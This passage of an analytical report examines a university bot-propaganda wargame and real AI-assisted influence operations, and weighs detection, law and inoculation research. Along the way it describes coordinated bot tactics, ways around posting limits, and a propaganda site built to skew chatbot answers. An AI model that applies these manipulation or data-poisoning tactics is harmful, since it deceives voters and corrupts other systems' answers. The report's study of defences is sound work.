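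Kingston's organisers have every post, so they could apply the same method to rumours the teams invented, counting how many citizens repeated each rumour, how many disputed it and how long it lasted. They could then compare the results with changes in voting preference, which the Clemson researchers couldn't observe. This might be a better use of the game than estimating a swing.

### AI-assisted campaigns in 2026

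AI has made propaganda easier to produce. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft doctrine for their campaigns. Whether such campaigns change public opinion is still an open question.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on two operations that had used ChatGPT. The Russian one ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America, through a fictional leader called Mia Clark. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. They wrote much of its published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings.

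Some of the fakes reached governments or the press. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a recording in which a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). In Peru, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake official email telling them to hold events that referred to a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

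OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and few of the campaigns it tracks score above 1 or 2. But a denial is evidence that officials noticed a claim, not that the public believed it. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports of success are unreliable.

The Iranian operation allows a more useful comparison because the same group tried two tactics. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. They placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2.

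Even the articles often drew little reaction from readers. The places that published them included the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication, so getting published there didn't require fooling an editor.

OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years. Those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Better-funded and better-staffed operations may be more likely to try this, so the tactic may not explain the whole difference. A false front isn't enough by itself to reach a large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that apparently reached fairly small audiences.

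The game reproduced quite well how campaigns reach people through the news, although Kingston's reporters came looking for material, while the Iranian operators had to approach outlets one at a time. Most of the teams' posts were more like the Iranian comments, which real people largely ignored.

#### The network that X removed

X described the 200,000 accounts as a suspected Chinese operation. Only 200 of them (0.1%) posted about American AI and energy policy, including the effect of data centres on electricity prices. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* had described a set of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated comments on the same subject.

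The larger number was more striking, but it is a very poor measure of the campaign's influence on the data centre debate. To judge that influence, researchers would need to know how many people saw the 200 accounts' posts and what those people did next. DiResta notes that platforms used to release data from such removals more often, which let outsiders check who had taken notice. The Stanford group she worked with published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024.

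#### Deepfakes in Australia

In September 2026, Australian researchers uncovered hundreds of Facebook pages with AI deepfakes of Australian politicians. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style* reports that the network was linked to an influencer business in Sri Lanka and that Facebook had monetised 10% of the pages, so the motive may have been advertising money. A business that earns money from attention has no need to favour one candidate. Its posts could still mislead voters and add to distrust without producing a swing towards any candidate.

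Deepfakes had played a small part in the federal election the year before. UTS called their arrival "underwhelming". The Australian Electoral Commission debunked seven prominent pieces of disinformation, including an old video, made without AI, of an official rubbing out votes marked in pencil.

Meanwhile, a website called Pravda Australia was publishing more than 150 stories a day, many from Russian propaganda sites. According to UTS, the site is meant to influence the answers of AI chatbots that draw on it, not to attract human readers. The game had no equivalent. If Kingston's citizens had asked a chatbot about the candidates, the teams could have tried to distort its answers as well.

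#### The US midterms

Storm-1516 increased its output before the November 2026 midterms, making fake stories in the first three months of the year at twice the previous year's rate, according to Meduza (2026). In September, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described attempts to undermine confidence in those countries' defences.

YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported, the day before the vote, that the operation had fabricated claims against three Democratic candidates. If the attribution is right, this shows an attempt to interfere. It doesn't show how many votes the stories changed, and neither would a defeat for one of the candidates.

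### Malicious AI swarms

In January 2026, researchers warned in the journal Science about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that coordinate and adapt. A swarm could try many versions of a message, measure how people respond and spread the most successful ones. UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* quotes the lead researcher, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, on the danger of "synthetic consensus", the false impression that everyone agrees.

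This concern is reasonable because people use the opinions around them as a guide. A swarm of bots could join an online community, behave normally for months and then appear to make up a large part of it. A detector that looks for copied text might miss the swarm because its messages would vary.

In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Schroeder also led the paper that gave the original warning. The researchers think the components needed for such swarms are improving quickly, but they expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first. People can supply local knowledge, established accounts and judgement, while AI writes, translates and varies the messages.

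Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm by five features: several agents, coordination, lasting identities or roles, adaptation to feedback, and some ability to divide work with limited human direction. A large volume of AI-written posts alone doesn't make a campaign a swarm. Their four levels of AI use help classify what happened in Kingston.

| Level | What happens | Closest example in the game |
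|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write or vary messages | A student posts slogans written by an LLM |
| Coordinated personas | Accounts with different identities serve one campaign under human direction | "Attractor" bots post and "booster" bots promote them |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | A program uses the likes on one post to write the next |
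| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate goals and reassign tasks | None reported |

Most of the tactics students described fit the first two levels. The team whose 39 bots liked every post by the fortieth used coordination but didn't need adaptation or any understanding of the audience. Kingston's result therefore doesn't show what a swarm can do. A more capable system might have been more persuasive, or it might only have been better at collecting likes.

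Swarms may exist on real platforms despite the lack of clear evidence, since the most capable ones would be the hardest to find. OpenAI can examine how people use ChatGPT, but it can't see how they use models on their own computers. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware produced political messages in the voices of different characters. Those experiments showed that writing the messages takes little computing power, but writing is a smaller part of the job than finding accounts and readers.

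The January paper recommends simulations of interacting agents as one defence. A later edition of Capture the Narrative could contribute by giving one team agents that revise their own plans and another team the same number of scripted bots. The organisers could rerun the election many times with each team, under the same posting limits, to see whether adaptation affects the result.

### Which tactics platforms might catch

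The teams' tactics ranged from very conspicuous activity to almost ordinary campaigning. The ratings below are rough judgements because platforms don't publish enough about their detection systems to calculate percentages.

| Tactic | Detection of coordinated accounts | Limits on automated access |
|---|---|---|
| The same 39 accounts liking every post within minutes | Likely to catch it | Would help if the limits cover likes |
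| Posting every ten minutes, day and night | Likely to catch it | Would reduce it sharply |
| "Attractor" and "booster" roles | Might catch it over time | Would help a little |
| Flooding a citizen's notifications | Likely, especially if users complain | Would reduce it |
| Posing as a news outlet | Might catch it | Little effect |
| Reasonable-sounding posts with misleading statistics | Unlikely to catch it | Little effect |
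| Searching for undecided voters | Unlikely to catch it | Would help if the limits cover reading |

Detection systems can look for regular posting times, duplicated text and accounts that repeatedly act together. It might be a coincidence if 39 accounts liked the same post within minutes once, but not if they kept liking the same posts together all month. Platforms can also see login patterns, devices and internet addresses, which outside researchers usually can't.

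Real people coordinate too. Party volunteers might share a candidate's post in a group chat and all like it within five minutes. If a platform removes every group that does this, it will silence genuine supporters, but waiting for stronger evidence will give bots more time to operate. Vassar and colleagues note that studies of whole campaigns can identify coordinated groups, but often only afterwards, and that the methods used in these studies may not work on new tactics.

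AI can help hide duplication, but it can also leave evidence. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses repeated wording and instructions that had leaked into the text to work out how an AI-driven campaign generated its articles. The paper is most relevant to careless operators, since a careful one could check posts for leaked instructions before publishing.

Limits on automated access would have changed Kingston more than any other simple defence. An average scoring team made about 6,000 posts a day. With a daily limit of 50 posts per account, its 40 bots could have made only 2,000. The limit would hardly have affected the simulated citizens, who averaged about 42 posts a day, and a real platform could set it lower because most people post much less.

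The team could get back to 6,000 posts by using 120 bots, so a limit works only if new accounts are hard to obtain. Closing the official programming interface wouldn't stop a determined campaign, because an operator can have software control an ordinary web browser instead. That method is slower and less reliable, and it leaves other signs for a platform to look for. Closing the interface would also hinder researchers and harmless bots.

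None of this would do much about CtN_QUT's approach of finding undecided voters and discussing a candidate's credibility, which human campaigners also do. The bot accounts are fake, but a platform can find that out only by investigating who runs them.

Organisers could test these defences in Kingston by replaying the campaign with a posting limit or with a rule that ignores likes from accounts that always act together. They could then count the bots each rule stopped and the simulated citizens it penalised by mistake.

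### What Australian law covers

Australian electoral law mainly deals with who is responsible for a political message, not whether a person or a machine wrote it. Under the Commonwealth Electoral Act, paid electoral advertisements must state who authorised them. So must other electoral messages from parties, candidates and certain political organisations, or from people acting on their behalf.

If Hawthorne had been an Australian candidate and his campaign had engaged a student team, the team's election posts would generally have needed an authorisation. A student who supported him independently and posted for free usually wouldn't have needed one. The rule is harder to apply to likes, because a booster bot can make a message popular without publishing one of its own.

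An authorisation can reveal a hidden sponsor, but the sponsor's claims may still be false. The Act prohibits material likely to mislead people about how to cast their vote, such as false instructions for filling in a ballot paper. This is much narrower than a ban on political lies. It wouldn't normally cover a false story that Castillo planned to close a maternity ward, because the story would affect which candidate people chose, not how they marked the ballot.

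South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have laws against misleading political advertising, but Australia had no national equivalent at the 2025 federal election. In November 2024, the federal government abandoned a bill that would have given the communications regulator more power over how platforms handle misinformation. Opponents had argued that it threatened free speech. Regulation is difficult partly because many of the posts that looked most effective in the game were misleading without being plainly false, and a regulator would have to decide which posts counted as opinion.

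A different law makes it a crime to act covertly or deceptively for a foreign government in order to influence Australian politics. That could cover an operation like the Russian one in Latin America, whether or not it used AI. Prosecutors would still have to identify the people behind it, prove their connection with a government and bring them before an Australian court. The law would be much harder to apply to a foreign business that made political deepfakes only for advertising money.

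Researchers raised the same difficulty before Victoria's state election in November 2026. In The AIMN's *How AI ‘pink slop’ is hijacking Australian news and threatening election integrity* (2026), Luke Heemsbergen of Deakin University says it is extremely difficult to blame a particular producer when material moves so easily between platforms. The researchers want enforcement to focus on the systems that distribute the material and the money that platforms make. For the network of deepfaked politicians, Australian authorities would ask why Facebook had monetised any of the pages, and they could do so without first finding everyone who had made the videos.

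## Testing what the players learned

Platforms and electoral law catch only some bot campaigns, so it matters whether people can recognise them. UNSW's organisers hoped that building bots would help students do this. Before the game, Pearce told UNSW that players might learn "what it looks like when you're seeing this artificial content" by producing it. Afterwards, the players were no more confident that they could spot bots, and they reported much less guilt about spreading misinformation, though both results are harder to interpret than they seem.

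### Inoculation and the games built on it

The organisers based their hopes on inoculation theory. Psychologists try to prepare people for misinformation by exposing them to a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body with a weakened virus. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the two usual parts of the treatment, a warning that somebody may try to mislead you and a refutation given in advance. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) calls the intended result "mental antibodies". Teaching people about a common technique, such as using emotional language to mislead, could protect them against many different false claims.

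In the game Bad News, players use six common techniques to create and spread their own misinformation on a simulated social network. The examples are humorous and their flaws are easy to see, so players are exposed to a weakened form of misinformation. Cranky Uncle takes a similar approach to climate misinformation.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested how long the protection lasts. They had 674 people either play Bad News or do a control task, then asked them how reliable they found misleading content. In a separate experiment with 1,825 people, they tested a written message about climate misinformation. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

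| | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

An effect of 0.78 is large. It means the average player trusted misinformation less than about 78% of the control group did. Nine days later the figure was about 59%, and chance could explain the remaining difference between the groups. But the 95% confidence interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.50, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect had gone. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* points out that more people than expected dropped out of the game experiment, leaving it smaller than planned. The two experiments also measured different things, so the table isn't a fair comparison of games and text.

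How much of the lesson people remembered was the best predictor of how long its effects lasted. This suggests that organisers should repeat the main lessons after a game ends.

#### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who decides that all news is fake will also rate misinformation as less reliable. Researchers separate this from better judgement with signal detection theory, which compares how often people flag false headlines (*H*) with how often they flag true ones (*F*):

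*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a higher *d′* means someone is better at telling the two apart. In the invented example below, both players flag more false headlines after a game, but only one has become better at judging them.

| | False headlines flagged | True headlines flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
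| After, more suspicious | 80% | 53% | 0.77 |
| After, more skilled | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

A 2023 re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, cited in Pfander's *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, concluded that inoculation games did not help people tell true news from fake. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) found that both games and videos consistently did, across 33 experiments with 37,025 people. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford calls the meta-analysis a direct rebuttal of the earlier work, which covered only eight studies, and quotes the researchers' finding that inoculation did not make people more suspicious in general.

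The larger analysis is better evidence, though one of its researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped create Bad News. It also doesn't establish how useful the skill is outside an experiment. The 2023 review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covered 42 studies. It found that inoculation made people find misinformation less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to share it. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements against climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, but no better at judging the other statements.

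People who are asked to find manipulation right after a lesson on it know what to look for, but nobody prompts them on social media. For this reason, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested people in a social media feed and found that inoculation was much less effective there (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

### Why Kingston was an unusual inoculation

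Vassar and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their survey result is "contrary to what inoculation theory predicts", because Capture the Narrative left out much of what the theory requires. Players were trying to make the most effective propaganda they could, rather than receiving a weakened dose, and nobody had to refute any of it.

Many players may not have read much of the content their teams posted. In Bad News, people choose the misleading messages themselves, but in Kingston, LLMs could write thousands of posts a day for a team while the students worked on the code. A student could therefore rank high on the leaderboard and understand the trending algorithm well, but have had little practice at recognising misleading statistics.

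The survey also measured a different skill from the one inoculation games teach, which is recognising manipulative content, whoever wrote it. The organisers asked about spotting bots. Readers can't tell from a post's accuracy alone whether a bot wrote it, so someone who had learned to recognise misleading arguments might reasonably feel no better at identifying the accounts behind them.

### The survey before and after

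The organisers surveyed 256 students before the competition and 83 afterwards. Students answered most of the attitude questions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The organisers then matched each student's earlier and later answers and compared them with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits this kind of scale because it doesn't assume that answers follow a bell curve. The test works as follows:

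1. Subtract each student's first answer from their second, and leave out anyone whose answer didn't change.
2. Rank the remaining changes by size, ignoring their direction. Changes of equal size share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the increases and, separately, those of the decreases.
4. Calculate how often chance would produce totals at least that far apart if increases and decreases were equally likely.

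Suppose eight students rate the statement "I would feel guilty", and their answers change by +2, +1, +3, 0, +1, −1, +2 and +1. The calculation leaves out the student whose answer didn't change. The increases have a rank total of 25.5 and the single decrease has 2.5, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. Six of the eight students gave higher ratings, but the sample is too small for the result to meet the usual 5% threshold.

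The real survey produced these results.

| Subject | Median before | Median after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of bots on public opinion | 1 | 1 | Above .09 |
| Concern about bots | 2 | 2 | Above .09 |
| How often bots produce content | 2 | 2 | Above .09 |
| Confidence in detecting bots | 3 | 3 | Above .09 |
| Guilt, regret, shame, anxiety and the need to correct misinformation | 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | Below .0001 |

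Scores on the influence question could hardly have risen, because at least half the students had chosen the strongest possible answer before the game.

A *p*-value above .09 also doesn't prove that nothing changed. With 83 matched pairs, a test like this would usually detect a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations but often miss a smaller one. The effect of the game Bad News had fallen to 0.24 after nine days, and the organisers don't say how long after the competition the students answered.

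### Confidence is not skill

Students could have become better at spotting bots without feeling more confident. Building a bot that holds a conversation teaches a beginner more about bots, but it also gives them good reason to doubt that they can recognise one, especially if they had expected bots to post the same slogan all day. A finalist quoted on Open Forum said it was "really difficult to distinguish between genuine and manufactured posts". If that is true, a player who came out feeling confident would have overestimated their ability to spot bots.

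The organisers also asked students whether they could tell simulated citizens from other teams' bots, but only after the game. The paper reports that 59% were "unable" to, counting neutral answers as failures. This figure can't show what students learned, because there are no answers from before the game to compare it with.

A short test before and after the game would be much more informative. Each time, students could sort the same kinds of posts into those by bots and those by people, and the organisers could calculate *d′*. The posts would have to include some by real people, since LLMs wrote for both the citizens and the bots in Kingston. The organisers should also count how many human posts students wrongly flag, because a game that merely made players more suspicious would add to the "liar's dividend" the organisers warn of, in which people doubt real content and can dismiss genuine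 critics as bots.

### Whether players stopped feeling guilty

Before the game, students typically agreed that they would feel guilt and regret about deliberately spreading misinformation. Afterwards, they were typically neutral or disagreed. The change was large and almost certainly not due to chance. The *p*-values ranged from about 1 to 13 in a million, so they would remain very small after any reasonable correction for the number of questions.

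Vassar and colleagues suggest that competitive games with no real consequences "can erode the emotional friction" of spreading misinformation, which would be worrying in an exercise meant to make people more resistant to it. But the students may have been describing what they had just done. Before the competition, they had to imagine spreading falsehoods, probably to people, whereas by the end they had spread them to software in a game whose rules told them to. A student could feel no guilt about that without having become more willing to mislead people outside the game.

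The students' other answers support this more innocent explanation. Before the game, they leaned against making misinformation, including on an employer's instructions, with average answers between 3.67 and 3.79. These answers didn't change significantly after the game. If it had made students more comfortable with real deception, the answers would probably have shifted, although people can still state a principle while caring less about breaking it.

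Carelessness is a less convincing explanation. Bored students who ticked the middle box would have pulled the guilt medians towards 3, but they would also have pulled the medians for the other questions towards 3, and those hardly changed.

The organisers could test these explanations by asking each question twice, once about Kingston's simulated citizens and once about real Australians. If guilt fell only for the simulated citizens, players had learned that software can't be hurt. If it also fell for real Australians, the organisers would have a serious problem.

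### Missing students and a missing control group

Of the 256 students who took the first survey, 83 took the second. Vassar and colleagues compared the technical skills of those who stayed and those who left and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.407). They conclude that students probably left because of the time commitment. But the comparison doesn't show whether students who felt bad about writing propaganda were more likely to stop playing or ignore the second survey. If they were, the fall in guilt would look larger than it was. For example, if guilt fell by two points among the 83 and not at all among everyone else, the average fall across all 256 would be about 0.65.

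The dropout is probably less damaging than it looks, because many of the missing students may barely have played. The 277 students were in 108 registered teams, about 2.6 per team. At that average, the 42 teams that scored had roughly 108 members. If all 83 respondents came from those teams, they made up about three quarters of the active players. Readers could check this if the organisers published how many respondents belonged to a scoring team.

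There was also no control group, so nobody knows how similar students who didn't play would have answered in October. News about bots or an ordinary university course could have changed the players' views, or cancelled out a change the game produced. The organisers could solve this by choosing half the teams at random to play a month later, and having everyone take both surveys before the second group began.

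A test would need more players to detect a small effect. With 40 students in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations. That would be enough to detect the immediate effect of Bad News. Detecting the effect of 0.24 that remained after nine days would take about 270 students per group, nearly twice as many in total as signed up for the competition. The number would be higher still because teammates influence one another.

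### The call for digital literacy

In their January 2026 article, the organisers concluded that Australia urgently needs digital literacy so that people can recognise fake content. Mackey-Laws had earlier presented the competition as training students to detect and defeat AI misinformation. The survey provides no evidence that the competition taught them to do this. The organisers acknowledge in their July paper that the game "did not deliver the bot-detection inoculation that motivated our design".

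The game included no digital literacy course, so it can't show whether a good one works. Its evidence that propaganda is easy to produce doesn't show that education will protect people from it. The experiments with Bad News and similar lessons are a better basis for the organisers' recommendation. They suggest that such lessons do protect people, but that the effect is often modest and the lessons need repeating.

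Vassar and colleagues give two main reasons for the disappointing result. There was no structured defensive phase, so students practised manipulation without learning to detect it, and four weeks may have been too short to change attitudes. The first reason is more convincing. Bad News has a large immediate effect after a single game, so four weeks should have been enough if the activity had taught the right skill.

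The players were also an odd group for measuring digital literacy, since about 89% had used the programming language Python before. Masood told Mackey-Laws that older adults, teenagers and people with lower digital literacy were particularly at risk, but few such people were likely to take part in a month of bot programming at a university.

### The ethics of teaching manipulation

Running a bot campaign was the skill students most clearly practised. Before the competition, 75% had never used an official programming interface to interact with a social platform, and 88% had never done so unofficially. Afterwards, half agreed that building a bot for Legit Social was easy. The paper says experienced programmers found it "surprisingly easy", but even those with more than three years of Python gave an average answer of 2.28, between agree and neutral. Students with no Python averaged 3.20.

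Pearce defended the exercise to Mackey-Laws by saying, "we're not teaching people to build bots to manipulate others". The organisers did teach students to build bots that manipulate, so the defence depends on what students do with the knowledge. The added danger is probably small, because most of the players could already program, anyone can buy access to an LLM, and the supplied code worked only on Legit Social. Someone who wanted to run a real campaign would still have to find accounts and an audience.

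But even a small risk needs a benefit to justify it. Capture-the-flag contests can be defended against the same objection because a student who breaks into a badly configured server also learns which setting to fix. Kingston's players learned that 39 quick likes could put a post on the homepage, but they never had to design a trending algorithm that would ignore those likes. Until the organisers can show that players become better at resisting manipulation, the strongest argument for the game is its value as research.

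Unlike the Zurich experiment on Reddit, the wargame used a closed platform, which kept the falsehoods away from the public but does little to control what players retain afterwards.

Vassar and colleagues recommend holding structured debriefs every week, which could help with that. A useful debrief might show a team one of its false claims and the citizens who changed their votes after reading it. The team could then write a refutation, which would supply one of the missing parts of inoculation. The debrief would also give students who had found the work upsetting a chance to say so.

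Players can also come across nasty material that nobody planned, because LLMs write content during the game. A University of Maryland classroom game about content moderation includes two simple precautions. Teachers read out a content warning before play, and players can use an "X-card" to skip something uncomfortable without explaining why (EViD, 2026).

### Adding a defending side

In later editions, the organisers plan to reward players for identifying and neutralising rival teams' bots during the campaign. *Cognitive Wargame concept*, an outline for a different game, shows how players might do this. In that game, after one group has spread its posts, another looks for reused usernames, sudden emotional spikes and bot-like timing, then responds with countermeasures such as lateral reading, which means leaving a post to check what other sources say about its claim.

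The scoring would need a larger penalty for wrong guesses than the quarter of a point DARPA used. DARPA's penalty worked with 39 bots among 7,038 accounts, where accusing everybody would have scored about −1,711. If Kingston's 42 scoring teams had used all 1,722 of their accounts, accusing everybody would have scored +722, because bots were so common. The penalty would have to be more than 0.43 points to give that strategy a negative score. A full point would be simple and would teach defenders that silencing a genuine user does harm.

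Defenders could still win by learning a way to spot bots that is useless outside the game. Software runs both the citizens and the bots, so defenders might most easily tell them apart by noticing that citizens post 42 times a day and bots post 150 times. Some human volunteers should therefore play ordinary users in Kingston. A few would be enough, but defenders should lose a lot of points for accusing them.

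A defensive phase would also allow a better test of the original idea. The organisers could randomly assign teams to attack or defend first, then give everyone the same detection test halfway through. If attackers improved as much as defenders, building bots would have educational value. If only defenders improved, the organisers could drop the attacking role from versions for younger students.

### On the Fence and later editions

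School students already play simpler versions of the game. In October 2025, UNSW and Day of AI Australia launched Win the Farm for Years 7 to 10 (ages roughly 12 to 16). It continues the story of George Orwell's *Animal Farm* after the pig Snowball's exile. Napoleon runs for election against a new candidate, Hetty the hen, and students choose a bot's personality, subjects and tactics to help one of the candidates (UNSW, 2025).

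On the Fence, the game in which the animals of Coolabah Creek vote on a health product, followed in November 2026. Students ran their agents on a fictional platform called GumDrop and could change strategy during the two weeks of play. Meanwhile, local media covered the campaign and pollsters questioned the animals. The top teams in Years 7–8 and Years 9–10 were each to receive A$1,500.

Day of AI Australia's version improves on the university game mainly by requiring students to complete a lesson on health literacy and AI with their teacher before they compete. That lesson can provide the warning and refutation that Kingston lacked. However, the steps set out for players don't include hunting for other teams' agents. The organisation says students will learn to combat misinformation, but their task in the contest is to manipulate the conversation.

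The animals were due to vote on 13 November, and Day of AI Australia was due to announce the winners on 16 November. Web and news searches found neither the winners nor the result of the vote. By early December, the 2026 university edition that UNSW had promised had not appeared in them either.

There is no published evidence yet on what students learn from the school games. Kids News (2025) reported that students at a Day of AI Australia session at Ballina Coast High School gained "direct insight" into how algorithms shape opinion by designing a bot, but didn't describe a test. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the organisation's workshops, not its bot games. Its survey collected 205 responses before the workshops and 163 after, which suggests that schools are a better place to measure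 learning.

Teachers could give students a short detection test before the lesson, another after it and a third after the competition. The change between the second and third tests would give a first indication of whether two weeks of running bots adds anything to an ordinary lesson. Classes that took the lesson but skipped the competition could be the control group, and a fourth test a month later would show how much students remembered.
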